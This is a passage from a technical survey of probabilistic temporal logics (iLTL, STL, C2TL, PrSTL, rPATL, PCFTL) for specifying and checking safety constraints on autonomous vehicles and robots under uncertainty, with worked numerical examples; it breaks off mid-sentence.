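Let m_t be the expected share of the fleet in A after t steps. A tenth of the taxis in A stay there and nine tenths of those in B arrive, so

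m_{t+1} = 0.1m_t + 0.9(1 − m_t) = 0.9 − 0.8m_t

With m₀ = 1, the solution is m_t = 0.5 + 0.5(−0.8)^t. The shares start at 1, 0.1, 0.82, 0.244 and 0.705, and continue to swing around 0.5 by smaller and smaller amounts. The largest share after the start is 0.82, so the constraint holds. It would fail if the learned switching probability were 0.92 instead of 0.9, because the share after two steps would be 0.853.

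PCTL's "always" does not express this constraint, since P(G ¬inA) is the probability that a single taxi never enters A. Here every taxi keeps returning to A with probability 1, which is no problem as long as they don't all return together. A version of PCTL with step intervals can limit the share at one chosen step t:

P≤0.85(F[t,t] inA)

The constraint requires one such formula for every t from 1 onwards. The first two are enough for this chain, but in another, the taxis might pass through a hundred other zones before all arriving in A at once, so no finite number of these formulas covers every chain.

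The share m_t is also only an average. In a fleet of 100 taxis that move independently, the expected number in A after two steps is 82, but the probability that more than 85 are there is about 18%. With 10,000 taxis, the probability that more than 85% are in A is negligible. An operator of a small fleet should therefore set the limit on the expected share well below 85%.

### Temporal logic over distributions

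Kwon and Agha (2004), in *Linear Inequality LTL (iLTL)*, define a logic whose basic statements are linear inequalities on the distribution over states. LTL operators then connect the distributions at successive steps. The taxi constraint is

X G(m_A ≤ 0.85)

where m_A is the share in A at the current step. A formula can also compare zones, as in G(m_A ≤ 2m_B), or limit an expected cost.

iLTL cannot express what happens to an individual taxi. Suppose half the fleet starts in each zone. The shares stay at 50% whether no taxi ever moves or every taxi switches zones at every step. These two fleets satisfy the same iLTL formulas, although a taxi that starts in B reaches A only in the second fleet. PCTL can express that difference, so neither logic can replace the other.

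Checking is straightforward if the distribution converges to a limit that is not on the boundary of any inequality, because after a certain number of steps the distribution is so close to the limit that the inequalities' truth values stop changing. In the taxi example, the share's distance from 0.5 after t steps is 0.5 × 0.8^t. From the second step on, this distance is at most 0.32, so the share stays at or below 0.82, which is under the bound of 0.85. If the bound were 0.5, the truth value would never stop changing, because the share alternates above and below 0.5 forever.

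In general, the problem is connected to the Skolem problem, an old open question in number theory that asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever contains a zero. The shares in the taxi example follow such a recurrence, m_{t+2} = 0.2m_{t+1} + 0.8m_t, and so does the probability of being in a given state of any finite chain. Mathematicians have solved the Skolem problem for recurrences that use at most the last four terms, but they know no algorithm for the general case. Akshay, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2015) show in *Reachability Problems for Markov Chains* that a program that could always decide whether the probability of being in a state ever equals a given number would solve the Skolem problem. Deciding whether the probability always stays below a given number is at least as hard.

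Korthikanti, Viswanathan and colleagues (2010) take the same view of MDPs in *Reasoning about MDPs as Transformers of Probability Distributions*. At each step, the policy's choices turn the current distribution into the next one. They prove that model checking is undecidable in general and identify restricted classes of formulas and policies for which it is decidable.

Recent methods avoid the general problem by looking for an invariant, a set of distributions that contains the first distribution, satisfies the limit everywhere and cannot be left in one step. For the taxis, the condition m ≤ 0.85 is not an invariant by itself. If nobody is in A, 90% of the fleet will be there at the next step. Adding a lower limit solves this:

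0.0625 ≤ m ≤ 0.85

A share of 0.0625 leads to 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.85, and a share of 0.85 leads to 0.22. Shares in between lead to values between 0.22 and 0.85, so once the fleet's share is between 0.0625 and 0.85, it stays there. The share after the first step is 0.1, which is in this range, so the constraint holds at every later step.

*MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) automates this search for MDPs. The program starts with linear inequalities with unknown coefficients, then searches for coefficients and a policy that together form an invariant. One of its two algorithms handles only memoryless policies, and it finds a solution whenever one of the chosen form exists. The other also handles policies with memory.

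A safe policy may need to be random. Suppose all taxis are at a depot, each can drive to zone A or B, and at most 60% may be in either zone at the next step. Giving every taxi the same fixed instruction sends them all to one zone, whereas tossing a coin for each taxi meets the limit on average. Akshay and colleagues show that some constraints require a policy with infinite memory. So if their program finds no invariant, the constraint may still be satisfiable, either by a more complicated policy or with an invariant that the chosen inequalities cannot describe.

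## Constraints under uncertain perception and over real-valued signals

A car approaching an obstacle has a real-valued position and speed, which its sensors measure with some error. PCTL can refer to these quantities only through labels such as "closerThan2m". Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the labels with inequalities between real numbers, and several extensions of STL attach a probability to each inequality.

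### Signal temporal logic

A signal gives the values of some quantities at every moment. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give STL this grammar:

φ ::= μ(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂

Here x is the current value of the signal, μ is a function that the engineer chooses, and I is a time interval. F_I φ means that φ holds at some time in I, and G_I φ means that it holds throughout I. For example, a car might have to keep at least 2 m from an obstacle for eight seconds and slow to 1 m/s or less within the first five. With distance d and speed v, this is

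G[0,8](d − 2 ≥ 0) ∧ F[0,5](1 − v ≥ 0)

Each signal also has a robustness score, which measures how clearly it satisfies or violates the formula:

- The inequality μ(x) ≥ 0 has the score μ(x).
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- G_I takes the lowest score in the interval, and F_I takes the highest.

If the car never comes closer than 2.3 m and slows to 0.9 m/s in time, the two parts score 0.3 and 0.1, so the whole formula scores their minimum, 0.1. A negative score would mean a violation. Taking the minimum compares a distance with a speed, which makes sense only if the engineer has chosen comparable scales.

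*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compares six paths of a delivery robot. One has robustness −0.15 because it crosses a forbidden region. Another avoids the region but scores only 0.01, and the other four score 0.25. Five paths satisfy the formula, but a small disturbance could make the 0.01 path violate it.

Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis are generally undecidable for STL. But scoring a single recorded signal is easy, and planners usually consider only a finite number of time steps.

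STL contains no probabilities. HyperPSTL, the logic used in the engine experiment, adds them by comparing random runs, while chance-constrained temporal logic (C2TL) adds them to the individual inequalities.

### Chance-constrained temporal logic

C2TL is the language that Ghosh and colleagues cite when they mention extensions of temporal logic beyond PCTL. Jha, Raman and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*, designed it for vehicles that learn the positions of walls and obstacles from noisy sensors. The basic statement is a linear inequality, a·x + b ≤ 0, where x is the planned state of the vehicle. The coefficients a and b describe the edge of an obstacle, and the perception system gives a Gaussian distribution for them. If ψ is a Boolean combination of such inequalities, the grammar is

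φ ::= Pr(ψ) ≥ 1 − δ | ¬φ | ∼φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂

Pr(ψ) is the probability that the coefficients take values that make ψ true of x. The temporal operators mean the same as in STL, so G[0,5](Pr(ψ) ≥ 0.99) requires this probability to be at least 0.99 at every moment of the five seconds.

Jha and colleagues keep probabilities out of the temporal operators because a mission's timing and order are usually certain, and because a perception system estimates the world at one instant. The second reason is more convincing for a parked truck than for a moving one, whose future position is also uncertain.

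One of the paper's example formulas requires the vehicle to reach its destination by a deadline, with Pr(x = x_dest) ≥ 1 − δ as the inner statement. If x_dest has a continuous distribution, equality has probability 0, so the engineer should instead require a position within some distance of the destination.

C2TL has two negations. Let w be the uncertain position of an obstacle on a straight road, and let φ be Pr(x ≤ w) ≥ 0.99 for a position x. The logical negation ¬φ means that this probability is below 0.99, so the evidence that x lies in front of the obstacle is too weak. The probabilistic negation ∼φ negates the inequality inside the probability, which gives Pr(x > w) ≥ 0.99, so there is strong evidence that x lies beyond the obstacle. If Pr(x ≤ w) is 0.7, then ¬φ is true, while φ and ∼φ are both false.

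Jha and colleagues prove that ∼φ implies ¬φ whenever δ is below 0.5. If ψ is false with probability at least 1 − δ, it is true with probability at most δ, which is less than 1 − δ. For δ above 0.5, ¬φ implies ∼φ instead. With δ = 0.8, the threshold is only 0.2, so φ and ∼φ are both true when ψ has probability 0.7. The theorem lets a planner replace ¬φ with the stricter ∼φ when δ is below 0.5, and ∼φ, like φ, is a lower bound on a probability.

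### From a probability to a distance

A planner cannot work directly with random coefficients, but for Gaussian ones it can rewrite each inequality without them. Let a have mean m and covariance matrix Σ, and let b be fixed. For a given x, the value of a·x + b is then Gaussian with mean m·x + b and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx). If Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable,

Pr(a·x + b ≤ 0) = Φ(−(m·x + b) / √(xᵀΣx))

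This is at least 1 − δ exactly when

m·x + b + Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) · √(xᵀΣx) ≤ 0

Suppose the perception system puts an obstacle at 10 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and δ is 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, the car must stop by

10 − 2.326 × 0.5 = 8.84 m

With δ = 0.001 the multiplier is 3.090 and the limit is 8.45 m.

The margin can also depend on x. Suppose a wall runs alongside the car, 2 m to the left, and the standard deviation of its estimated slope is 0.02. The standard deviation of the wall's estimated position is then 0.2 m at a point 10 m ahead and 0.8 m at 40 m. The formula allows the car to be up to 1.53 m left of its current line after 10 m, but only 0.14 m after 40 m, so the permitted region narrows with distance. When δ is at most 0.5, inequalities of this form are convex second-order cone constraints, which solvers handle efficiently.

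### Compiling a formula for a solver

An obstacle on a map has several edges, and the car avoids it by being on the outer side of at least one. This "or" makes the permitted region non-convex. For a rectangle, Jha and colleagues' method introduces variables z₁ to z₄, each 0 or 1, and a very large number M:

aᵢ·x + bᵢ − M·zᵢ ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, 4

z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ < 4

Setting zᵢ to 1 effectively switches off inequality i. The last line ensures that at least one inequality remains.

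The four inequalities must hold together with probability 1 − δ. The planner uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. So it is enough that each inequality fails with probability below δ/4. For δ = 0.01, this raises the multiplier from 2.326 to 2.807, and a standard deviation of 0.5 m then requires a margin of 1.40 m instead of 1.16 m. The extra 24 cm is wasteful because a switched-off inequality practically never fails and does not need a failure allowance of δ/4.

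More 0–1 variables record whether each subformula is true at each time step. "Always" takes the minimum of its subformula's variables over the interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum. Jha and colleagues add linear equations for the vehicle's motion and a quadratic objective to minimize, such as fuel consumption, which gives a mixed-integer conic program. Any plan that satisfies this program also satisfies the C2TL formula, but because of the approximations, the solver may find no plan even when one exists.

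### Case studies with C2TL

In the first of four case studies, a vehicle had to reach a point on a map with uncertain walls and an uncertain obstacle. The planner took 4.1 seconds, compared with 25.2 seconds for an earlier method, and chose a longer route because the short one was too risky. Jha and colleagues then simulated the plan 10,000 times. The vehicle hit something in 8 runs when the permitted violation probability was 0.01, and in none when it was 0.001.

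In the second study, a car passed a trailer that might change lanes. The permitted probability was 0.015 and the measured one was 0.0004. Both plans were more than ten times as safe as required, and a less cautious approximation could have allowed plans with lower objective values.

The third study shows how the same C2TL formula can lead to more cautious driving when the perception system is less certain. A car had to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle, with a permitted collision probability of 0.0001. The planner accelerated past the obstacle before the oncoming traffic arrived. When Jha and colleagues made the standard deviation of the traffic's estimated speed ten times larger, the planner waited for the traffic to pass.

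These simulations do not test the perception system. The first study drew wall positions from the same Gaussian distributions that the planner assumed. The low violation rates therefore support the mathematics of the compilation, but the simulated rates would be just as low even if real walls followed a different distribution.

### What PCTL and C2TL each lack

An engineer who wants to use PCTL for such a car has to divide the real numbers into cells. For a road section of 100 m by 10 m, cells of 10 cm give 100,000 positions. With 100 values for each of two velocity components, the model has a billion states.

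PCTL also has no direct way to represent a belief about the present, because its probabilities concern only what happens from a given state onwards. The engineer could add an initial state that moves at random to one of the obstacle's possible positions, but would then have to update the chain's transition probabilities after each sensor reading.

C2TL cannot bound the probability of a whole run. The formula G[1,100](Pr(safe) ≥ 0.99) limits the risk at each of 100 time steps to 0.01. At that limit, the probability that all steps are safe is only 0.37 if the errors are independent, as with the per-step limit on lane keeping in PμTL. It is 0.99 if a single error affects all steps equally, and 0 in the worst case, where exactly one step fails in every run. PCTL can state the intended constraint on the whole run as P≤0.01(F≤100 ¬safe).

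### Distributing the risk

The union bound avoids this limitation. If each of the 100 steps fails with probability at most 0.0001, the whole run fails with probability at most 0.01, regardless of how the errors depend on one another. For the obstacle at 10 m, the multiplier rises to 3.719, so the car must stop at 8.14 m instead of 8.84 m.

Splitting the risk equally across steps is inefficient because the car is not close to anything at most steps of a trip. Suppose it passes near an obstacle at only one of the 100 steps. Giving the other 99 steps a risk of 0.00001 each leaves 0.00901 for the critical one. The margin shrinks from 1.86 m to 1.18 m at that step and grows to 2.13 m at the others, which makes no difference if the obstacle is more than 2.13 m away at those steps.

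Jha and colleagues automate this redistribution. Their program first solves the problem with equal shares and finds the constraints that have slack. It reduces the shares of those constraints, divides the freed risk among the constraints that limit the plan, and solves the problem again. The value being minimized cannot rise, because a larger share only loosens a constraint. (The printed pseudocode subtracts the old shares from the new ones, which would give the freed risk the wrong sign.) In the fourth case study, with a total risk of 0.01, four rounds shortened the path by 6% and took 119 seconds.

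The union bound is exact for mutually exclusive events, not for independent ones as Jha and colleagues describe it, although the difference is negligible for small probabilities. The bound is much too cautious when one error causes all the failures. If a truck is parked and the car never updates its estimate of the truck's position, only the point of closest approach matters, and a single margin for 0.01 would protect the whole run.

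### PrSTL and planning over beliefs

*Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) introduced probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), which is very similar to C2TL and was developed at about the same time. PrSTL has only the probabilistic negation and permits any threshold, even those for which a formula and its negation are both true. The compiled program therefore needs two 0–1 variables for each subformula and time step instead of one. Formulas that use only "and" and "always" over single inequalities need no 0–1 variables, so the planning problem stays convex if the objective is convex and the motion is linear.

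Sadigh and Kapoor emphasize learning during operation more. Their controller updates the distributions from new sensor data and replans at every step. In one experiment, a quadrotor had to fly below a ceiling whose position was estimated only from sensed points, and stay in the safe region with probability 0.95 at each step. The first estimate put the ceiling too high, and the quadrotor would have hit it without updates. Each round of planning took less than two seconds. The method assumes that an "always" formula holds beyond the planning horizon, so a plan can satisfy its constraints and still lead to a position from which no safe plan exists.

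*Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) introduces a separate logic with the same name. Stochastic signal temporal logic (StSTL) also bounds the probability of each inequality, but engineers typically use it for systems whose motion is random, for instance because of wind.

A car can also reduce its uncertainty by getting a better view. *Active Perception and Control from PrSTL Specifications* (2021) plans over beliefs, which are Gaussian distributions over the current state. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, updates the belief after each observation.

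*Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) describes beliefs by their precision, the inverse of the variance, which adds up across independent measurements. A standard deviation of 0.5 m corresponds to a precision of 4, and a second measurement with a standard deviation of 0.25 m adds 16. The total of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22 m, so the stopping limit moves from 8.84 m to 9.48 m. The planner assumes that each future measurement will equal its predicted value. But a closer look may show that the obstacle is at 9.3 m, so the car has to plan again after measuring.

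Formulas in Gaussian distribution temporal logic can refer directly to the mean and covariance of the belief. For example, F(σ ≤ 0.2) requires the standard deviation of the system's position estimate to be at most 0.2 m at some point. C2TL cannot state this directly, because σ affects its formulas only through the probabilities of inequalities.

### The risk of a whole formula

Lindemann and colleagues define risk for the STL formula as a whole. Each random run has a robustness score, so the score is a random variable, and a risk measure summarises its distribution. They treat the negated score as a cost and use two main measures. The value at risk at level 0.9 is the cost that 90% of runs do not exceed. The conditional value at risk at level 0.9 is, for a continuous distribution, the average cost of the worst 10%.

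Suppose two lane-keeping controllers each stay 0.5 m inside the lane in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, the first crosses the line by 0.1 m and the second by 2 m. Both have a violation probability of 5% and a value at risk of −0.5. The conditional value at risk averages the worst 10% of runs, half of which cross the line, so it is (0.1 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.2 for the first controller and (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 for the second. Both controllers would satisfy or violate the same PCTL and C2TL bounds on crossing the line.

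The method needs only independent sample runs, so it also works for neural networks in a simulator. Lindemann and colleagues used it to compare four neural-network controllers on a double left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. Their upper bound on the value at risk holds for any continuous distribution but needs many runs when the level is high. At 95% confidence, a finite bound requires at least 185 runs at level 0.9 and at least 18,445 at level 0.99.

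*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) criticizes these logics for combining all requirements into a single formula, so that a slight risk of collision and a slight risk of discomfort affect the same score. In a risk-aware rulebook, each rule has its own risk measure and threshold, and an explicit order determines which rules take priority. Only risk above the threshold counts, so once the collision risk is acceptable, lower-priority rules can determine which of two plans is better. The model also allows other road users to react to the car. For example, a pedestrian may be more likely to cross if the car slows down.

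### Predictors that output intervals

Many learned predictors give a range of values instead of a single number. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) introduces STL-U, a version of STL for such ranges. A prediction strongly satisfies a formula if all values in the ranges satisfy it, and weakly satisfies it if some do.

*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) applies STL-U to predicted blood glucose, which must stay above 70. Suppose a network predicts 90 to 120 in ten minutes, 65 to 110 in half an hour and 50 to 68 in an hour. The prediction strongly satisfies the constraint over the first ten minutes, weakly satisfies it over the first half hour and strongly violates it over the full hour. If each range has 95% confidence, the confidence that all of them are correct can be much lower,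 for the same reason as with C2TL's steps.

*Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (2023) uses intervals without probabilities. Its verdicts are certain if the intervals contain the true values, but a learned predictor can rarely guarantee that.

Conformal prediction can turn any predictor's output into an interval that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate, without assuming a Gaussian distribution. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) applies it to STL. Suppose a network predicts a run's robustness score before the run ends. An engineer collects 99 calibration runs not used in training and, for each, subtracts the actual score from the predicted one. If the 95th smallest of these errors is 0.4 and the network predicts a score of 0.6 for a new run, the lower limit on that run's actual score is 0.2.

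The actual score is at least this limit with probability at least 95%. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. The guarantee applies to the score of the whole formula, so it needs no union bound over time steps.

However, the 95% guarantee is an average over all runs. If 4% of runs take place in fog, the lower limit could be wrong in every one of them and the overall rate could still be 95%. The guarantee also weakens when conditions change. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.03 between calibration and use, the rate may fall to 92%. A monitor that makes the car brake causes such a change, because the calibration runs did not include that braking.

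Three papers from 2025 address several of these problems. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* concerns guarantees that still hold when the distribution changes by a limited amount. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* deals with situations such as a car that may turn either left or right, where one interval covering both would be too wide to be useful. In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, the formula is learned from data, and conformal prediction is part of the training.

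### When the perception model is wrong

C2TL's guarantee depends on the distributions that the perception system reports. The table shows the probability that the obstacle is nearer than the stopping point when the system reports a distance of 10 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The two stopping points correspond to risks of 1% and 0.01%.

| Actual situation | Stop at 8.84 m | Stop at 8.14 m |
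|---|---|---|
| the report is accurate | 1% | 0.01% |
| the standard deviation is 1 m | 12% | 3.1% |
| the obstacle is on average 0.5 m nearer | 9.2% | 0.33% |
| in 5% of cases, the sensor has missed an object at 5 m | 6.0% | 5.0% |

With a standard deviation of 1 m, the risk is 12 times the intended value in the first column of results but more than 300 times in the second. Errors in the model therefore increase the risk by the largest factor when the bound is strictest. If the car uses the margin for 0.01% at each of 100 independent steps, the total risk should be at most 1% by the union bound, but it is actually 96%.

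Sadigh and Kapoor argue that the Gaussian assumption is not very restrictive, because it covers Bayesian linear classifiers and approximates many single-peaked distributions. The assumption does not cover the case in the last row of the table, where a detector sometimes overlooks an object and measures the wall behind it. The resulting distribution has two peaks, and a wider margin around the wall gives almost no protection.

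Some papers state this dependence as a condition. *Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis to Satisfy Temporal Logic Constraints under Sensor Faults* (2022) proves that a controller satisfies a formula of Gaussian distribution temporal logic with probability 1 if its Kalman filters stay within certain accuracy bounds.

Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems*, drop the Gaussian assumption and require each inequality to hold for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. For a permitted risk η, the multiplier becomes √((1 − η)/η). At η = 0.01 it is 9.95 instead of 2.326, so the car must stop at 5.03 m. No smaller multiplier is enough, because an obstacle that is at about 5.03 m with probability 1% and at 10.05 m otherwise also has a mean of 10 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The larger multiplier protects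 against unusually shaped distributions, but not against a wrong mean or standard deviation.

A less drastic remedy is to measure the multiplier. An engineer can compare the perception system's estimates with accurately measured distances and divide each error by the reported standard deviation. Conformal prediction then replaces 2.326 with a suitable high value among these ratios. If that value is 4.1, the car stops at 7.95 m.

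This requires at least 99 independent measurements for a risk of 1% and at least 9,999 for a risk of 0.01%. The measurements must resemble the situations in which the car will drive. Confirming a rate as low as 0.01% with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent measurements with no violations. Jha and colleagues also tested bounds of one in a million and below, and confirming one in a million would take about three million measurements. Their solver computes a margin for such a bound in seconds, but the margin depends on the far tail of a Gaussian distribution, where a perception system's developers usually have no data.

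## Constraints on policies, opponents and counterfactuals

A PCTL bound on an MDP must hold under every policy. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) defines each P operator to range over all policies separately. A negated bound holds if at least one policy violates the bound, so ¬P<0.8(F goal) means that some policy reaches the goal with probability 0.8 or more.

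### One policy for two bounds

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two actions, α and β. The robot may bump into something and still arrive, so for either action, the probability of bumping into something and the probability of arriving can add up to more than 1.

| Action | P(F goal) | P(F crash) |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| β | 0.5 | 0.01 |

An engineer wants a policy that reaches the goal with probability at least 0.8 and crashes with probability at most 0.05. The obvious attempt in PCTL is

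¬P<0.8(F goal) ∧ ¬P>0.05(F crash)

This formula is true because α meets the goal bound and β meets the crash bound. But no single policy meets both. A policy that chooses α with probability w reaches the goal with probability 0.5 + 0.4w and crashes with probability 0.01 + 0.19w. The goal bound requires w to be at least 0.75, and the crash bound requires it to be at most 0.21.

One can also rule out every other PCTL formula using an example from Song and colleagues. Two states, s and r, each lead in one step to a final state A, B or C. The actions "left" and "right" are available in both states, and "middle" only in r.

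| Action | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| right | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| middle (only in r) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For any set of final states, the probability of reaching it under "middle" lies between the probabilities under the other two actions. Adding "middle" therefore changes no maximum or minimum probability, so s and r satisfy the same PCTL and PCTL* formulas. They differ on the requirement that a single policy reach A with probability at least 0.4 and C with probability at least 0.3. In r, choosing "middle" meets this requirement. In s, a policy that chooses "left" with probability w reaches A with probability 0.5 − 0.2w and C with probability 0.1 + 0.3w, so w would have to be both at most 0.5 and at least 0.67, which is impossible. No PCTL or PCTL* formula is therefore equivalent to the requirement.

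PCTL has this difficulty only during the search for a policy. Once a learned policy is fixed, the model becomes a Markov chain, on which P≥0.8(F goal) ∧ P≤0.05(F crash) expresses exactly what the engineer wants.

### Multi-objective queries

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, study the missing type of constraint. A multi-objective query asks whether some policy σ satisfies

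Pr^σ(φ₁) ≥ r₁ ∧ … ∧ Pr^σ(φₖ) ≥ rₖ

where each φᵢ can be any LTL formula. The robot's crash bound becomes Pr^σ(G ¬crash) ≥ 0.95.

The algorithm first uses a product construction to turn each LTL formula into the task of reaching certain final states. It then solves a linear program. The variable y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. For every state s that is not final, the expected number of departures minus the expected number of arrivals must equal the probability of starting there:

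Σₐ y(s, a) − Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) · y(s′, a′) = start(s)

A run enters a final state at most once, so the expected number of arrivals in it equals the probability of reaching it. Each bound is then a linear inequality. If the program has a solution, the policy chooses action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y(s, a′) over all actions a′.

For the robot, the program consists of y_α + y_β = 1, 0.9y_α + 0.5y_β ≥ 0.8 and 0.2y_α + 0.01y_β ≤ 0.05, with both variables non-negative. It has no solution. The highest goal probability achievable under the crash bound is 0.58, and reaching 0.8 would require accepting a crash probability of 0.15. The best achievable combinations of goal and crash probability form the Pareto curve, which is often more useful to an engineer than knowing only that the constraints cannot all be met.

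Etessami and colleagues prove that the algorithm takes polynomial time in the size of the MDP. The time can be doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formulas, but this is already true for a single formula. The exact Pareto curve can have too many corners to list in polynomial time, but a close approximation can be computed efficiently.

The policies for these queries may need memory and random choices. Random choices call for some caution in a safety constraint. A robot that chooses α with probability 0.21 meets the crash bound of 0.05 on average, but it crashes with probability 0.2 whenever it chooses α. An operator who finds that unacceptable must also limit the risk of each action.

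Engineers can also use multi-objective queries to check a system one component at a time. They might claim that if a perception module satisfies φ₁ with probability at least r₁, the planner that uses its output satisfies φ₂ with probability at least r₂. The claim holds if no policy for the planner's inputs satisfies φ₁ with probability at least r₁ and φ₂ with probability below r₂. A PCTL implication between two P operators does not express this, because each operator ranges over the policies separately.

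### Other agents as opponents

A car's controller cannot control the choices of other road users. A stochastic game can model this situation as an MDP with several players, each with their own actions. Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards (rPATL) extends PCTL to such games by putting a coalition of players in front of the P operator. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P⋈b(φ) means that the players in C have strategies that meet the bound on the probability of φ whatever the other players do. A similar operator bounds expected rewards, such as energy use.

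Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, give the example of control software that can always stop a vehicle safely with probability at least 0.99, regardless of other road users. In rPATL, this is

⟨⟨car⟩⟩P≥0.99(¬crash U stopped)

With an empty coalition, the bound must hold for all choices, as in PCTL. PCTL formulas do not mention players, so they cannot separate the car's choices from everyone else's. In a game with a single choice between a safe state and a crash, ⟨⟨car⟩⟩P≥1(F safe) is true if the car makes the choice and false if a pedestrian does, but every PCTL formula has the same truth value in both cases.

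For a controller that has already been trained, however, PCTL is often enough. Fixing the car's policy leaves an MDP in which only the other road users make choices. A PCTL constraint must hold under every policy, which here means whatever they do, so P≥0.99(¬crash U stopped) is the right constraint. The logic rPATL is needed to determine whether a suitable controller exists and to compute one. It also has the same problem as PCTL with two bounds, since each ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ may refer to a different strategy.

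### Solving the game

If the players take turns, the checker repeatedly updates each state's value, which approaches the probability of reaching the target. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) gives the update rule, which takes the maximum over actions in states where the coalition moves and the minimum in all others. The rest of the checking works as in PCTL.

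The calculation is different when players move at the same time. Suppose a car passes a cyclist on the left or right just as the cyclist swerves left or right. The table gives illustrative probabilities of passing safely.

| | Cyclist swerves left | Cyclist swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| Car passes on the left | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Car passes on the right | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Always passing on the left guarantees only 0.90. To find the best random strategy, let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of passing on the left and right, and maximise v subject to

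0.9x₁ + x₂ ≥ v, x₁ + 0.8x₂ ≥ v, x₁ + x₂ = 1

with neither probability negative. The solution is x₁ = 2/3, which guarantees a safe pass with probability 0.933. A model in which the players take turns would give 0.90 if the cyclist could react to the car and 1.00 if the car could react to the cyclist. In a longer game, the entries of the table are the expected values of the next states, and the checker solves one such linear program per state in every round. Kwiatkowska and colleagues implement this in the tool PRISM-games. The computation is exact for formulas with a step limit and approximate for others.

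The constraint treats other road users as if they wanted to cause a crash. A pedestrian who tries to get hit will often succeed, so even a good controller may fail a bound of 0.99. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore extend rPATL to Nash equilibria, in which no side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the notation of *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (2025), an example is

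⟨⟨car : cyclist⟩⟩max≥1.9(P(F carHome) + P(F cyclistHome))

which asks for an equilibrium in which the two probabilities add up to at least 1.9.

The difference can be large. In one of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' examples, a player can guarantee a payoff of only 2 against a hostile coalition, but gets 6 in an equilibrium where everyone cooperates. However, an equilibrium gives no protection from a driver who makes a mistake, so it is a weak basis for a safety guarantee.

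### Games with neural perception

Learned components enter these games most directly through perception. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes a type of game in which each agent observes the others and the environment through a neural network classifier. The classifier maps their states, which may be continuous, to one of a list of percepts. The agent then acts on the percept, and its own state changes according to explicit probabilities.

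*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) uses such a game for vehicle parking and computes approximately optimal strategies against an opponent. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), Yan, Santos and colleagues compute equilibria for an automated parking system and for aircraft collision avoidance. They also show that the usual exact method, which works backwards from the last step, can produce arbitrarily bad equilibria.

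Because the trained network is part of the game, the analysis accounts for its misclassifications, which is an advantage over a formula that assumes correct labels. However, the analysis covers only situations that the game's states can represent, and these may not include fog.

### Had the policy been different

After a crash, an investigator may ask whether another policy would have prevented it. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, introduce probabilistic counterfactual temporal logic (PCFTL) for such questions. Its main operator is

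I@t.P⋈b(φ)

where I is an intervention, usually a change of policy. The formula is true of an observed run if φ would have met the bound had I taken effect t steps before the end of that run. With t = 0, it concerns the future under the new policy, and if I is also empty, it is the ordinary P operator. The path formula φ can combine temporal operators as in PCTL*, but each needs a time limit.

Suppose a car with policy π has crashed, and I replaces π with a more cautious policy π′. Then

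I@5.P≥0.9(G[0,5] ¬crash)

means that the car would have avoided a crash with probability at least 0.9 if π′ had taken over five steps earlier. Another operator, Δ, bounds the difference between the probabilities under two interventions. For the future alone, the policy quantifiers of HyperPCTL can express such comparisons, but they cannot refer to what would have happened in a past run.

Simulating π′ from the state five steps before the crash would give an average over all circumstances, but the investigator wants the result under the circumstances of this run, which may have included a patch of ice that no label records.

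PCFTL therefore needs a structural causal model, which writes each step as

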